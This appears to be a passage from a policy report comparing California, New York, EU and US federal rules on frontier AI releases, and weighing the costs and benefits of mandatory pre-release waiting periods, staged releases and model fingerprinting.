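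State and European laws are binding, but they mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, developers also report to the EU's AI Office and, in most cases, have outside evaluators test their models. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code.

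| | Binding? | Minimum wait | Government access before release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | No | None | Up to 30 days | By government |
| White House accord | No | None | Not among its terms | Auditor of internal controls |
| California's act | Yes | None | None | Developer must disclose any |
| EU AI Act and code | Act yes, code no | None | Report to the AI Office | Usually, under the code |

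The federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so its report would be due around the start of February 2027. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission and one of the task force's vice-chairs, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, Baker Botts reports. A small developer may be unable to pay its staff through a month-long wait without sales. Competition law could also make it risky for rivals to agree on when to release products, so a shared wait might need the government's involvement.

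### The case against mandatory waits

People lose the use of a better model while they wait for it. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026), in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warn that even the voluntary 30-day review could delay businesses' access to new abilities. Suppose a model would bring its users $10 million of benefit a day, so a month's wait costs $300 million. If it has a 1% chance of a serious flaw and a month of tests would find that flaw 30% of the time, the cost-benefit test used earlier for software packages requires the flaw to cost at least

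$300 million / (0.01 × 0.3) = $100 billion.

By this estimate, a month's wait is worthwhile for a model that could help cause a pandemic but not for a slightly better writing assistant. A rule should therefore apply only to models with dangerous abilities.

The loss also doesn't grow with each release. If every model comes out 30 days after the developer finishes it, users stay only a month behind, because staff can build the next model while the last one waits. A pause in training, however, can delay every later model as well.

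A national rule would leave out developers abroad, as the rule left out Osprey. A 30-day wait would erase a country's three-week lead over foreign companies, but not a six-month one. The administration gives this concern a lot of weight, and the task force's stated aims include keeping the United States ahead in AI. China also restricts releases, however. Since 2023, it has required security assessments and registration for many public AI services, though officials there are mainly concerned with the content the services produce.

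Falling behind also does the most damage if the foreign model is as dangerous as the delayed American one. If the foreign model is less capable, a hasty American release would still give attackers something the foreign model doesn't, and waiting prevents that.

The most practical objection is that waiting periods delay defensive uses. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in widely used software, so Anthropic gave it first to companies and open-source developers who could repair their own systems. The June order's 30-day window comes before even such trusted partners get a model. If somebody else releases an equally capable model during that window, attackers could start looking for flaws while defenders are still waiting.

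A staged release avoids much of this problem by giving defenders access before everyone else, much as some update tools exempt security fixes from the wait. The early group has to stay small, because each additional partner is another place from which someone could steal access. Anthropic chose not to block these partners' dangerous requests automatically, since defenders need to make some of them, so it relied on choosing trustworthy organisations.

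Any mandatory wait would also need a rule about when it starts. Under a 30-day wait, a developer could submit an early version, keep training it, and release a quite different model on day 30. Approval binding would prevent this by tying the wait to a fingerprint of the model's weights, but then even a small safety repair would restart the wait. A developer that found a minor fault on day 28 would have a reason to leave it in. The rule could allow repairs after a shorter wait if someone other than the developer confirmed that they were only repairs.
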